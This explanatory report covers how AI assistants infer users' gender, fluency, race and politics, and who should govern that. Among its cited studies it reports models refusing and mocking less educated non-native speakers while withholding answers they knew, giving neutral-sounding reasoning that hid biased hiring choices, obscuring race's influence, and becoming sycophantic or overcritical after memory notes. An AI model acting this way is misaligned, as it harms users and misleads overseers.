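# Who should decide how an AI assistant treats a user's inferred identity

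## What is an assistant's inferred picture of its user, and what is there to decide?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned statistical patterns from vast amounts of text. Names, grammar, slang and choice of subject vary with a writer's age, sex, schooling and origin, so the model also learns associations between ways of writing and kinds of people. When someone types a request, those associations can lead the model to infer traits of the user, which together make up the user's inferred identity. The inferences may be wrong, and the user usually sees neither them nor their effect on the answer.

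A user with a job offer might ask an assistant what salary to request. The message gives the job title and eight years of experience. It leaves out "a" or "the" in a few places, and it quotes a reference letter in which a former manager calls the candidate "she". The user has not mentioned gender or first language. The assistant might still suggest a lower salary than it would have if the same facts had come in a message that seemed to be written by a man who grew up speaking English.

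The example is invented, but researchers have measured both parts of it. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports an experiment that sent 80,000 queries to four models, keeping job and qualifications constant and changing only the candidate's first name and the matching pronouns. All four models recommended higher salary targets for the men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures apply only to the versions tested, and providers have since released newer models. The experiment also did not measure what people do with the advice.

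Support for the second-language half is less direct. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real users' Chinese prompts into English at graded levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of the results to 34 publicly downloadable models. Less fluent prompts drew worse answers. Each one-point rise in a measured aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale of answer quality. The prompts covered writing tasks such as editing and summarizing, and an AI judge did the scoring. The models may have given worse answers without classing anyone as a second-language writer, since they tended to mirror a prompt's thin vocabulary and loose organization, though not its spelling mistakes. Neither study combined the two cues.

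Adjusting to the person who asks is not objectionable in itself. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) audited ChatGPT by varying pronouns and whether the employee or the employer was asking. Switching between employee and employer moved the median recommendation by between $7,500 and $25,000 in four model versions. Employees and employers want different things from a negotiation, and the request makes clear which of them is asking. These reasons do not justify adjusting to gender, or to the persona that *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) attached to a similar question about jobs in Denver.

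### Stated, observed and inferred traits

*Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (European Data Protection Board, 2020) draws a useful distinction between data that people actively provide, data that a company observes as they use a service or device, and data that a company infers from either. The salary seeker's eight years of experience are a stated trait, and the phone's location, if the app reads it, is an observed one. The assistant infers that the user is a woman and that she learned English later in life.

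Someone who signs a message "Fatima" has stated a name, but any sex, religion or region the model associates with that name is inferred. The name then works as a proxy, a feature that stands in for a protected trait because the two are correlated. Protected traits are characteristics, such as sex, race and religion, on the basis of which anti-discrimination law restricts unequal treatment.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes the move from statement to inference as two hops. In its example, a woman asks for help with a note requesting sick leave. The first hop extracts her statements that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client document tonight. The second hop infers a possible ongoing health problem and pressure to work while sick, a conclusion given 78% confidence in the illustration.

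Their software records its conclusions, but an ordinary assistant doesn't have to. In the salary case, the pronoun may lower the figure even if the assistant never produces a sentence such as "this user is a woman". This is called implicit personalization, where cues about who the user is change the answer in a way the user didn't ask for. Researchers can look for the guess inside a model with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, but a user sees only the answer.

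### How an assistant becomes personalized

Information about a user's traits can reach an assistant in several ways. *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief by Sampson and Bogen (2025) for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights organization, begins with the prompt, the text the user submits. The software usually adds earlier messages from the same conversation, word for word or in summary. It also adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every request. A company can write one system prompt for all its customers, and many assistants let users add their own notes about tone, occupation or interests.

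Conversation history ordinarily doesn't carry over to a new chat. For memory, the software stores notes about the user, such as names, family members or preferences, and supplies them to the model in later conversations. An assistant can also search connected sources, such as a shopper's purchase history or an employee's files. Account settings hold simpler facts, such as date of birth, language and location, which the software can use to filter what the user sees.

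User modeling is closer to targeted advertising. Other AI models summarize a person's behaviour, compare it with that of other users and compress the result into a long string of numbers. Sampson and Bogen point out that it can be difficult to tell which characteristics the numbers represent, let alone show them to the user. A company can also further train the assistant's own model on chosen examples. Companies mostly do this for a profession or an organization, though they could conceivably train a model on one person's messages.

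A single product can combine these routes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists past chats, saved memories, the user's instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, depending on plan and region. The cue to the salary seeker's gender might therefore come from today's message, a remark from last spring or an email she never thought of as part of the conversation.

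### Four acts

Treating an inferred identity can involve four separate acts: making the guess, letting it change an answer, storing it, and using it for another purpose such as advertising. A rule about one of these acts may not affect the others.

Deleting every memory does not protect a user from a new guess based on their next message. Born and colleagues sent each query independently, so the models had no earlier conversation to draw on, and the salary gap still appeared. Conversely, a ChatGPT user can select "Don't mention this again" for a remembered detail, which makes the assistant refer to it less but leaves the chat or file it came from in place.

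Guesses that an assistant stores about a user raise a separate worry because they outlast the conversation that prompted them. In *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, Caswell (2026) reported in June that the profile includes things the user never typed. OpenAI confirms that the summary it shows users may omit details, including some it considers less relevant or unsuitable to include.

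When an assistant changes its answer based on a guess about the user, it can help or harm them, sometimes on the same evidence. Sampson and Bogen describe an assistant that adapts its explanations to a user's level of English. Many people would welcome that. But the same assistant might also infer the user's skills and recommend a narrower range of professions. For the salary seeker, shorter sentences and a lower figure could both follow from the same missing articles in their English, so a rule that allowed or banned all guessing could not permit one without the other.

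Advertising is the clearest case of an assistant's inferred picture of its user being used for another purpose. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, for users of its free and cheapest paid plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads do not influence answers, and advertisers never receive a user's chats or memories. But if a user has ad personalization switched on, past chats and memory can help select the ad, and so can the current conversation, "including personalized model responses". An answer shaped by a guess about the user can therefore affect which ad the user sees.

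People seem to judge these acts differently. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their chat histories. The participants were more often curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some wanted wrong or distorted inferences corrected or removed. Others would accept accurate ones as long as they were not shared. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the company that runs the assistant using them. Eighteen people cannot represent the public, but their answers give reason to doubt that a single yes-or-no choice about "personalization" would capture what users want.

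### Four powers

Deciding can mean setting the default, overriding it, forbidding an act outright, or checking compliance. The default is what the assistant does when nobody has given it an instruction. It matters more than usual here because users are unlikely to give instructions about a guess they don't know exists.

For the salary question, a sensible default might be for the assistant to consider the job, experience and city, and ignore gender and fluency. An override would let the user bring gender back in, perhaps to ask how other women have dealt with a particular obstacle in pay talks. A prohibition would stop the assistant from suggesting a lower figure because of the user's sex, regardless of what anyone preferred, including the product's maker.

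Checking is the power that an individual user is least able to exercise. Born and colleagues note that an employer typically has the data to compare the terms it offers men and women, but a job candidate cannot see the advice that an otherwise identical person received. The lower figure looks reasonable on its own, so only someone who can send the same question many times, changing just the name, can find the gap.

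Different parties can have different powers over the same act. For ChatGPT's ads, OpenAI decides which signals the system may use, and the user can turn off the use of past chats and memory. OpenAI also forbids ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. The user can ask why a particular ad appeared, but asking doesn't let them inspect the system that chose it.

### Who could decide, and at what point

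Born and colleagues could not determine what caused the salary gap. It might come from the models' initial training text, later training on human feedback, system prompts, or the procedure for selecting each word of output. The cause affects who could remove the gap, because each possible decision-maker can change only some of these.

Providers, the companies that train the models and run or sell access to them, act first. They choose the training data, then adjust the model's behaviour, write the most basic instructions and design the memory, and they can revise any of this after release. The argument for letting providers decide is that only they can change the model itself and so correct a skewed answer for all its users at once.

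Developers build products, such as careers apps, on a provider's model. They influence the assistant after training, mainly through the system prompt and the data they connect. A developer knows what its product is for, so it can judge which user traits matter to the task better than the maker of a general-purpose model can.

Users act last, through the wording of a request and any settings the provider and developer have left open. The identity is theirs, and only they know whether the guess is true and whether they want the assistant to act on it. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* sides with users. It calls for settings that people can easily challenge and adjust, and for a way to verify that an assistant respects those settings. The second demand extends beyond the individual user because it includes audits of how companies process data.

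The groups whose traits the assistant guesses, here women and people writing in a second language, have no fixed place in this sequence. They could help design the tests run on a model before release, or bring complaints once it is in use. They have a claim to a role because a small difference in each conversation adds up to a burden on the whole group, and because their members are likely to know which assumptions cause harm.

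Lawmakers can set limits before anyone trains a model. Regulators mostly investigate and penalize afterward, though they also publish guidance in advance. Public authorities have the strongest claim to decide where a company would rather not comply, because only they can bind every provider and developer and compel them to produce evidence. Sampson and Bogen add another reason, which is that they doubt people can make informed choices across the dozens or hundreds of digital services they may use. A guest post on OECD.AI, *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, similarly argues that policymakers should write clear standards for companies on stored conversations so that users need not study the fine print, though it still leaves providers and users a share of the responsibility.

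## How does a model form a guess about its user, and can the guess be switched off?

The guess about the salary seeker's gender comes from how companies train language models. A model first learns by predicting the next word in existing text. Anthropic points out in a post on its Alignment Science Blog that predicting how a web forum discussion will continue means simulating the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and personality traits. A model predicts the next word better if it registers what kind of person is probably writing, so training favours models that do this, even if no engineer adds a component for gender or schooling.

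When the salary seeker sends her message, the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. The "she" in the reference letter therefore changes the numbers for the words that follow, and so do the missing articles. The last token's list ends up with some information from the whole message. The model uses that list to compute the first word of its answer, so any information in it about the writer can affect the salary figure.

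Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found that in several open-weight chatbots (models anyone can download and inspect), these traces of inferences about the user lie along directions in the activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of higher and lower values across the whole list. One pattern may go with female users and its opposite with male users, and a conversation can match either one strongly or weakly. The list may be thousands of numbers long, and the same numbers also encode everything else in the message, so there is no single "gender" number to delete.

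### Reading the guess with a probe

To build a probe, researchers collect conversations for which they know the right label, run them through the model and save the activations at one layer. They then fit a simple classifier to the saved numbers. For a trait with two values it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe changes only w and b, not the language model.

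An accurate probe shows that a simple formula can recover the label from the activations, but not that the model uses this information when it writes an answer. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the trait, such as a topic that more women than men raised in the training examples.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the examples used to train it. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on tasks that opened with an explicit or stereotypical statement about the user. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on new tasks of the same kind but 0.43 on natural conversations. On two other models, the score fell from 0.98 to about 0.4. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations. The labels for those conversations were the model's own multiple-choice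 guesses about the user, so even a perfect score would not mean that the guesses were true.

Asking the model what it has inferred is not a reliable substitute for probing it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes a small experiment on a model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Some probes identified the user's age group with 95% accuracy. When the experimenter asked the model for the age group, it overwhelmingly answered "child", regardless of who was writing. When a user of a different age took over a conversation unannounced, the probe's reading usually switched to the new age group within two exchanges.

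### Changing the guess to see what it does

To find out whether a guess affects the answer, researchers alter the activations while the model is running and leave the prompt alone. This is called steering. In its simplest form they add a direction d, multiplied by a strength N:

h′ = h + N · d

If steering a model along a direction changes its answer, the direction had some influence over that answer. Holmov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards chosen values of 13 user attributes, and 78% of its multiple-choice answers about the user flipped. Random changes of the same size flipped 13%. Steering could also change the protagonist of a story when the request stayed the same. But when they steered one attribute, on average 37% of the answers about the others flipped as well. The guesses overlap inside the model, so it is hard to change one without changing others.

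### Stated identity against stereotype

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether users can settle a model's guess about their identity by saying who they are. It used 14,000 scripted conversations with three open-weight models from Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. The conversations covered 13 groups, defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. Each simulated user either named their group or gave a neutral greeting, then asked for advice over six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. These items were neutral in some conversations and matched a stereotype in others, sometimes of a group other than the one the user had named.

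The researchers trained their probes on the introductions alone, with a "no information" category for users who had disclosed nothing. Without stereotypes, the models mostly kept a stated identity in their activations and did not openly assign one to users who had stated none. But when users who had not stated an identity mentioned stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian in 98.8% of cases, up from 7.4% without the stereotypes. On Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

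Stating an identity helped the models guess correctly, but didn't always prevent wrong guesses. When users introduced themselves as white or non-binary and then mentioned items associated with another group, the probe on Gemma favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one. Llama's activations pointed to the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases.

When the simulated user asked outright, for example, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. The guess showed up more in responses to indirect requests. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, the user asked Llama for a story about a festival from their own culture, and Llama's story featured Korean street food and K-pop.

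### Guesses from questions with no cues

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions from education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, such as what to know before going on a cruise. The models had to reason about who was asking and pick the person's gender, race, income, location and education, each from two options. The researchers counted any pick as a failure, because the questions held no evidence of these traits.

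GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Model size did not explain the difference. The largest Qwen 2.5 model rarely guessed race or gender, but it guessed a level of education for more than 95% of the questions. When models did guess, they mostly described the user as male, white, high-income, urban and highly educated.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a model forms a guess in ordinary use, because the models were instructed to guess and the list of options did not include "unknown". To its credit, GPT-5 declined anyway, but its activations may still have contained a guess that it did not write.

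Panda and colleagues checked whether three models' guesses about gender were associated with different answers. They compared each model's ordinary answer with versions written for a man and for a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer in meaning to the version that matched the model's guess. When GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "male", for example, its ordinary answer was an average distance of 0.93 from the man's version and 0.96 from the woman's. This is weak evidence that the guess affected the wording, because the subject of the question could have influenced both.

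### From an internal signal to a list of films

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) provides the closest link between activations and answers. The researchers had GPT-4o write matched five-turn dialogues that kept the same subject matter and differed only in small cues, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or the slang phrase "no cap". No dialogue named the user's identity, and each ended with a request for five films. The experiment used 50 matched pairs for each of nine groups and ran on five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

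The researchers first located the layers that mattered by copying activations from the cued dialogue into the neutral one and measuring how far the model's next-word probabilities shifted. At those layers, a larger gap between the two dialogues' activations tended to go with a larger change in the recommended films. The correlation reached 0.87 (1 would be a perfect match) for Asian cues on Llama 3 8B. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child shifted the recommendations on all five models, while cues suggesting a white user shifted them on none, perhaps because "white" was already close to the default.

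This signal may represent the user's race or just the subject the user brought up. A model could suggest films about Black culture to someone who mentions Kwanzaa because of the topic alone. Yan and colleagues say their design cannot separate the two.

Evidence from real conversations adds to that doubt. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 English conversations whose human participants had reported their own traits. They asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model than those in the steering experiments, to guess seven traits from one of their two datasets. It did better than the baseline of always guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models beat that baseline in some layers, but not by much.

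The researchers then added questions about pay, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of the conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than the user's traits did. Conversations about luxury travel were followed by higher salary suggestions than conversations about job hunting. Differences between groups of users were small, at most $883 for salaries. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower figures. A model can therefore give different advice to different age groups without guessing anyone's age.

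These results don't rule out that the salary seeker's assistant formed a guess about her. Her message contains a pronoun, which is a plainer clue than most ordinary chats contain, and English proficiency was the trait that the probes recovered best. Each test also used only one conversation, while an assistant's memory can draw on months of chats.

### Telling the model to ignore identity

An instruction is the easiest control to apply, and a user, developer or provider can write one. Panda and colleagues told their models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" where the question gave no clear clue. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. Guesses about education were harder to eliminate, and Claude 3.5 Haiku also kept guessing income and location more than other models did. Because the instruction also introduced the previously missing "Unknown" option, that option alone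 may account for some of the improvement.

It is easier to stop a model from stating a guess than to stop the guess from affecting its advice. In the study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base their advice on user characteristics, but this worked only for political questions. Yan and colleagues found that telling models to ignore demographics had little effect on film recommendations, and with Mistral 7B it sometimes made them more stereotypical.

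An anti-bias instruction that works in a simple test can also fail in realistic use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had commercial and open-weight models screen job candidates under four different anti-bias instructions. With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed the bias.

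### Removing the signal

The alternative is to edit the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks located the directions for race and gender, then moved each candidate's activations to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. This typically brought the gap in interview rates below 1%, and always below 2.5%. The edit worked on real résumés even though they had found the directions using artificial examples. On a standard test of general knowledge, scores fell by less than 0.5% for two models and by between 1% and 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. A cruder edit, which deleted the directions, left some models unable to give a valid answer.

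Yan and colleagues did subtract the direction itself. For a direction v of length 1, they replaced h with

h′ = h − α(v · h)v

With α set to 1, this removes exactly the part of h that lies along v. The researchers tried values as high as 5. On one Qwen model, removing the race direction cut the share of race-associated films by 12.8 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds of a film in a list of five. Scores on the same general-knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points. But in 18 attempts to remove one trait from dialogues that carried cues to two, content associated with the target trait fell significantly in only seven, and content associated with the other trait held steady in only three of those seven. The researchers add that suppressing age could remove suitable recommendations for a child along with the stereotypes.

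Replacing a model's guess about a user seems to be easier than removing it. In scripted conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered models towards the identity the user had stated. That identity then became the model's most likely description of the user in more than 77% of conversations, despite the stereotypes. When they steered towards "no information" for users who had stated nothing, answers to indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The correction that worked best therefore required users to disclose a trait that some would rather keep private.

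It may not be necessary to erase the trait, though. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) switched off selected internal features in Gemma 2 9B and reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, while the model could still recognize the demographic associations of names. This is encouraging if we want an assistant to understand "she" in a reference letter without suggesting a lower salary. But the method needs care, because removing one set of features in the education tasks increased bias overall.

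Even after a successful edit, the signal may remain in the model without affecting its behaviour. Yan and colleagues did not check whether a probe could still recover the trait afterwards. A model can behave evenly while the signal remains, as Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) showed in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave open-weight models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or white Americans. Approval rates were equal. Inside the models, however, the difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer, and when the researchers added it back at a sensitive layer, nearly all the affected decisions reversed. Steering towards one group changed far more decisions than steering towards the other.

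All of this requires direct access to a model's activations. Providers of closed models do not give users or the developers who build on them that access, so only the provider could apply such an edit to the best-known assistants. Researchers have also made these edits only in open-weight models far smaller than today's leading systems.

### Filtering the cues out

A filter could remove clues to a user's identity before the model reads the query. Removing the name and pronouns from the salary queries that Born and colleagues sent would have made the male and female versions identical, leaving no basis for the gap in the model's answers.

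In real messages, clues to identity are often mixed with other information. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. Some résumés named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, while others named Georgetown or Emory, and bias returned. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but removing the race direction inside the model shrank the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

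A more thorough filter would remove more of what the user wanted to say. Removing the college might weaken the advice, and removing the topic would leave no question to answer. The filter would also have to recognize a cue before removing it, so some system would still be detecting signs of identity.

An empty message doesn't produce a neutral picture of the user either. Holmov and colleagues averaged the user representations from their test conversations to find each model's default user. In all three models, the default user was male, European and middle-income, though the probes had low confidence in these traits. A filter that removes every departure from the default may therefore give everyone advice meant for a middle-income European man.

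### What a rule can reach

A company can turn off a classifier that runs as a separate program, such as one that estimates whether a user is a minor, and an auditor can check the code and logs to confirm that it no longer runs. A language model's guess about its user is not separate in this way, because the activations that carry the guess also carry the user's request. The available methods weaken the guess, sometimes a great deal, but no one has shown that any of them removes it completely. If a law banned all inference of gender, a provider could not currently prove that its assistant complied.

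A rule on making guesses can still cover separate classifiers and guesses that the model writes down, including in hidden notes. An auditor can look for both. Activations are harder to audit, because a probe may detect a trait that the model isn't using or miss one that a better probe would detect.

Saved notes about a user are easier to regulate because they leave records that an auditor can inspect and a company can delete. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents (2026)* shows that someone without access to the records can work out from an assistant's choices what it has retained, especially by asking well-chosen follow-up questions. An investigator might use the same approach to test whether a deleted detail still has an effect. The approach is also a privacy risk, and defences that hid the retained information could remove useful personalization.

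A rule on other uses of data can apply when the data moves from one system to another, for example from an assistant's memory to an advertising system. It won't cover a guess contained in the assistant's answer, as can happen with the ads in ChatGPT.

An auditor who can't see inside a model can still test whether its answers change by comparing its replies to paired messages, as Born and colleagues did by changing the candidate's name. The hiring experiments show that such tests need realistic detail, and the mortgage study shows that equal results can hide a difference that might matter under other conditions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent? (2026)* likewise concludes that tests of behaviour underestimate the demographic associations inside models. A regulator could set a limit on the gap in salary advice and enforce it with paired messages alone. But it would also need the power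 to make providers open their models to inspection if it wanted to learn whether the gap is likely to reappear in a situation nobody tested.

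## How do answers change with the inferred identity, and who gains or loses?

To find out whether an assistant treats people differently, researchers usually keep a request fixed, change only a cue to who is asking, and compare the answers, as Born and colleagues did. The method is older than chatbots. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) place their work at OpenAI in a tradition that includes a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent invented applications for thousands of jobs. Applicants with names like Emily or Greg got callbacks at a 50% higher rate than applicants with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

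### The fixed-request test

Chatbots complicate the comparison because they can give different answers to the same message sent twice. Eloundou and colleagues use the example of a request for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of all pairs, the woman will get education projects and the man engineering projects, purely by chance. In another quarter it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

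net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

Here the net rate is 25% − 25% = 0. If ChatGPT chose education for 70% of women and 40% of men, the net rate would be 42% − 12% = 30%.

Longer conversations are harder to test because a different first answer might change the user's next message, so researchers can't replay a real chat under a different name. Eloundou and colleagues used only opening messages. Yan and colleagues scripted both sides of their film dialogues, which allows a controlled comparison but doesn't test conversations that real users had.

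The test keeps the request fixed by design, so it leaves out differences in what groups of users ask about. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that these differences can matter more than users' traits. The test also doesn't show which of two differing answers is better, or what a person would do with either.

### Different cues, different results

The cue used to signal a user's identity greatly affects the results. Studies have typically used only one, according to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026). *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation with someone from the group, and an explicit label such as "User is a Black male". The study added these cues to questions about health, salaries and law whose correct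 answers did not depend on race or gender. It used 14.8 million prompts in all, with GPT-5.2 and two small open models.

In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects, at least one cue produced better outcomes for Black users while another produced better outcomes for white users, by margins too large to be due to chance. Gender results also reversed between cues in eight of the nine, including all three salary combinations. An auditor who relied on a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which group was favoured in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

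Answers differed little between Black and white users when tests signaled race through first names, but often differed when they used dialect or stated the user's race. Finding no difference in a test of names is therefore weak evidence that a model treats racial groups alike. One of the small models, OLMo 2, never classified a writer of African American English as Black when asked, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two. Wording can apparently affect advice even when researchers can't detect a guess about the user's identity, so a rule that covered only guesses would miss some of the differences that a rule about answers would catch.

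Tonneau and colleagues allowed only "yes", "no" or a number as an answer, so they could not observe changes in tone or explanation. They also used GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's developer interface, which may behave differently from ChatGPT.

### Stereotyped suggestions

OpenAI's study remains unusual because it used real requests. Eloundou and colleagues drew on 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT subscribers, sorted many of them into 66 common tasks, and generated new answers under names associated with different genders and races. They used another language model to judge whether each pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% across random prompts. It was highest for open-ended tasks, exceeding 2% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality by gender or race.

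Bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers, than before it. This supports the case for letting providers decide. The findings on race are less certain because the judge's ratings matched human raters' less closely for race than for gender.

Later work makes the overall result look less reassuring. Born and colleagues found their largest salary gap in a much newer model. A judge looking for harmful stereotypes could easily miss a gap between two plausible salary figures. Tonneau and colleagues add that names may be a poor way to detect differences by race.

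It can be hard to tell whether a suggestion is a stereotype. In OpenAI's study, recommending restaurants was one of the few tasks on which race scored worse than gender. The model might, for example, suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations both when users stated their race and when they only gave cues to it. When users asked about the influence of race, the chatbots' replies obscured it. The film experiments by Yan and colleagues have since produced similar results.

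A 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues found a more worrying pattern with dialect. As *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarizes it, models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only dialect implied it. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training may have taught the models to be careful about the word "Black" without changing what they associated with the dialect. Haq and Saldías tested two newer open models and again found that stating an identity and writing in a dialect affected answers differently.

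### Less accurate and less useful answers

Users can easily ignore a stereotyped restaurant tip, but they may not notice a wrong answer to a factual question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all answered the misconception questions less accurately for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. The differences were smaller on the science questions, and not statistically significant for GPT-4.

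Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users. In one reply, Claude called a question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude was sometimes withholding information it had, because it answered the same question correctly for other users.

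Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures and that few people introduce themselves this way. Zhou and colleagues used translated prompts, which are closer to ordinary requests, and compared the effect of fluency with that of model size. They estimate that a model ten times larger scores about 0.21 points higher on the five-point quality scale. A one-point drop in one aspect of fluency lowered the score by up to two-thirds of that amount.

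Much of this loss may have little to do with identity. How fully a prompt developed its ideas was among the strongest influences on the answers, and a vague request gives any model less information. When the researchers compared prompts with closely matched meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers. The salary seeker's missing articles may therefore matter less than how clear her message is. The burden still falls on people writing in a second language. Zhou and colleagues scored only the first reply, but they point out that someone who gets a poor one has to spend more time and effort correcting it.

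### Political leanings

People rarely label their political views and more often mention an opinion here and there. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One set of four opinions matched typical Republican positions and another matched typical Democratic ones, but neither named a party. They supplied the opinions through custom instructions (standing notes written by the user) or discussed them until ChatGPT saved them to memory. They then asked eight questions in new chats, and asked the same questions from an account with no stored opinions.

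When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT recommended finishing border barriers and setting term limits for Congress if the custom instructions contained Republican opinions. With Democratic opinions, it recommended automatic voter registration and investment in clean energy. None of the four opinions was about immigration or energy, so ChatGPT seems to have assumed that the user held other views typical of the party. Its choice of news stories and scientific developments showed no such pattern, and its answers on the effects of climate change were similar with either set of opinions.

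Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured the overlap in wording between pairs of answers, as the number of words both used divided by the number of different words in either. On average, the Democratic versions were closer to the neutral one (0.31 and 0.32) than the Republican versions were (0.25 and 0.26), which they take as support for other findings that ChatGPT leans left. But the two Republican versions, one using memory and the other custom instructions, overlapped by only 0.23, no more than Republican and Democratic versions did (0.24). Because they asked most questions only once, it is unclear from these scores whether the differences come from politics or ordinary variation, and the content of the recommendations is better evidence.

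Some users would welcome suggestions that suit their values, particularly on a question with no single correct answer. But they may also see fewer ideas they disagree with and not know that anything is missing. The experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether such answers harden anyone's views.

### A bad day becomes a lasting trait

Assistants can also guess a user's temperament. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model saves a note after an emotional conversation. Some simulated users described a painful event, such as losing a pet or a job, and asked for kindness. Others described a setback after someone approved work that contained errors, and said they were frustrated at being reassured. Five Claude models wrote notes on these conversations, then judged mathematical solutions, arguments and poems in new sessions with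 the notes loaded.

The correct judgment didn't depend on what had happened before, but after notes about kindness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the errors in 29.3% of incorrect solutions, up from 22.0% without memory. It also preferred the user's weaker poem to the other one 55% of the time, up from 21%. Notes from the frustrated users had the opposite effect, and Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1% without memory.

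Both kinds of user lose here, because neither gets a reliable opinion of their work. The notes were part of the cause. About 48% of the kindness notes and 92% of the other notes included an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, although the users had been talking about one episode in their lives. Liang and colleagues have not tested real users with long histories.

### When a guess helps

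People who ask the same question can need different answers. *IP-Dialog* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical users who ask for exciting weekend activities. One has previously asked about reading glasses, the other about when Santa is coming. An assistant that ignores this history suggests a dance club to both, while one that uses it suggests a garden club to the older person and a treasure hunt to the child.

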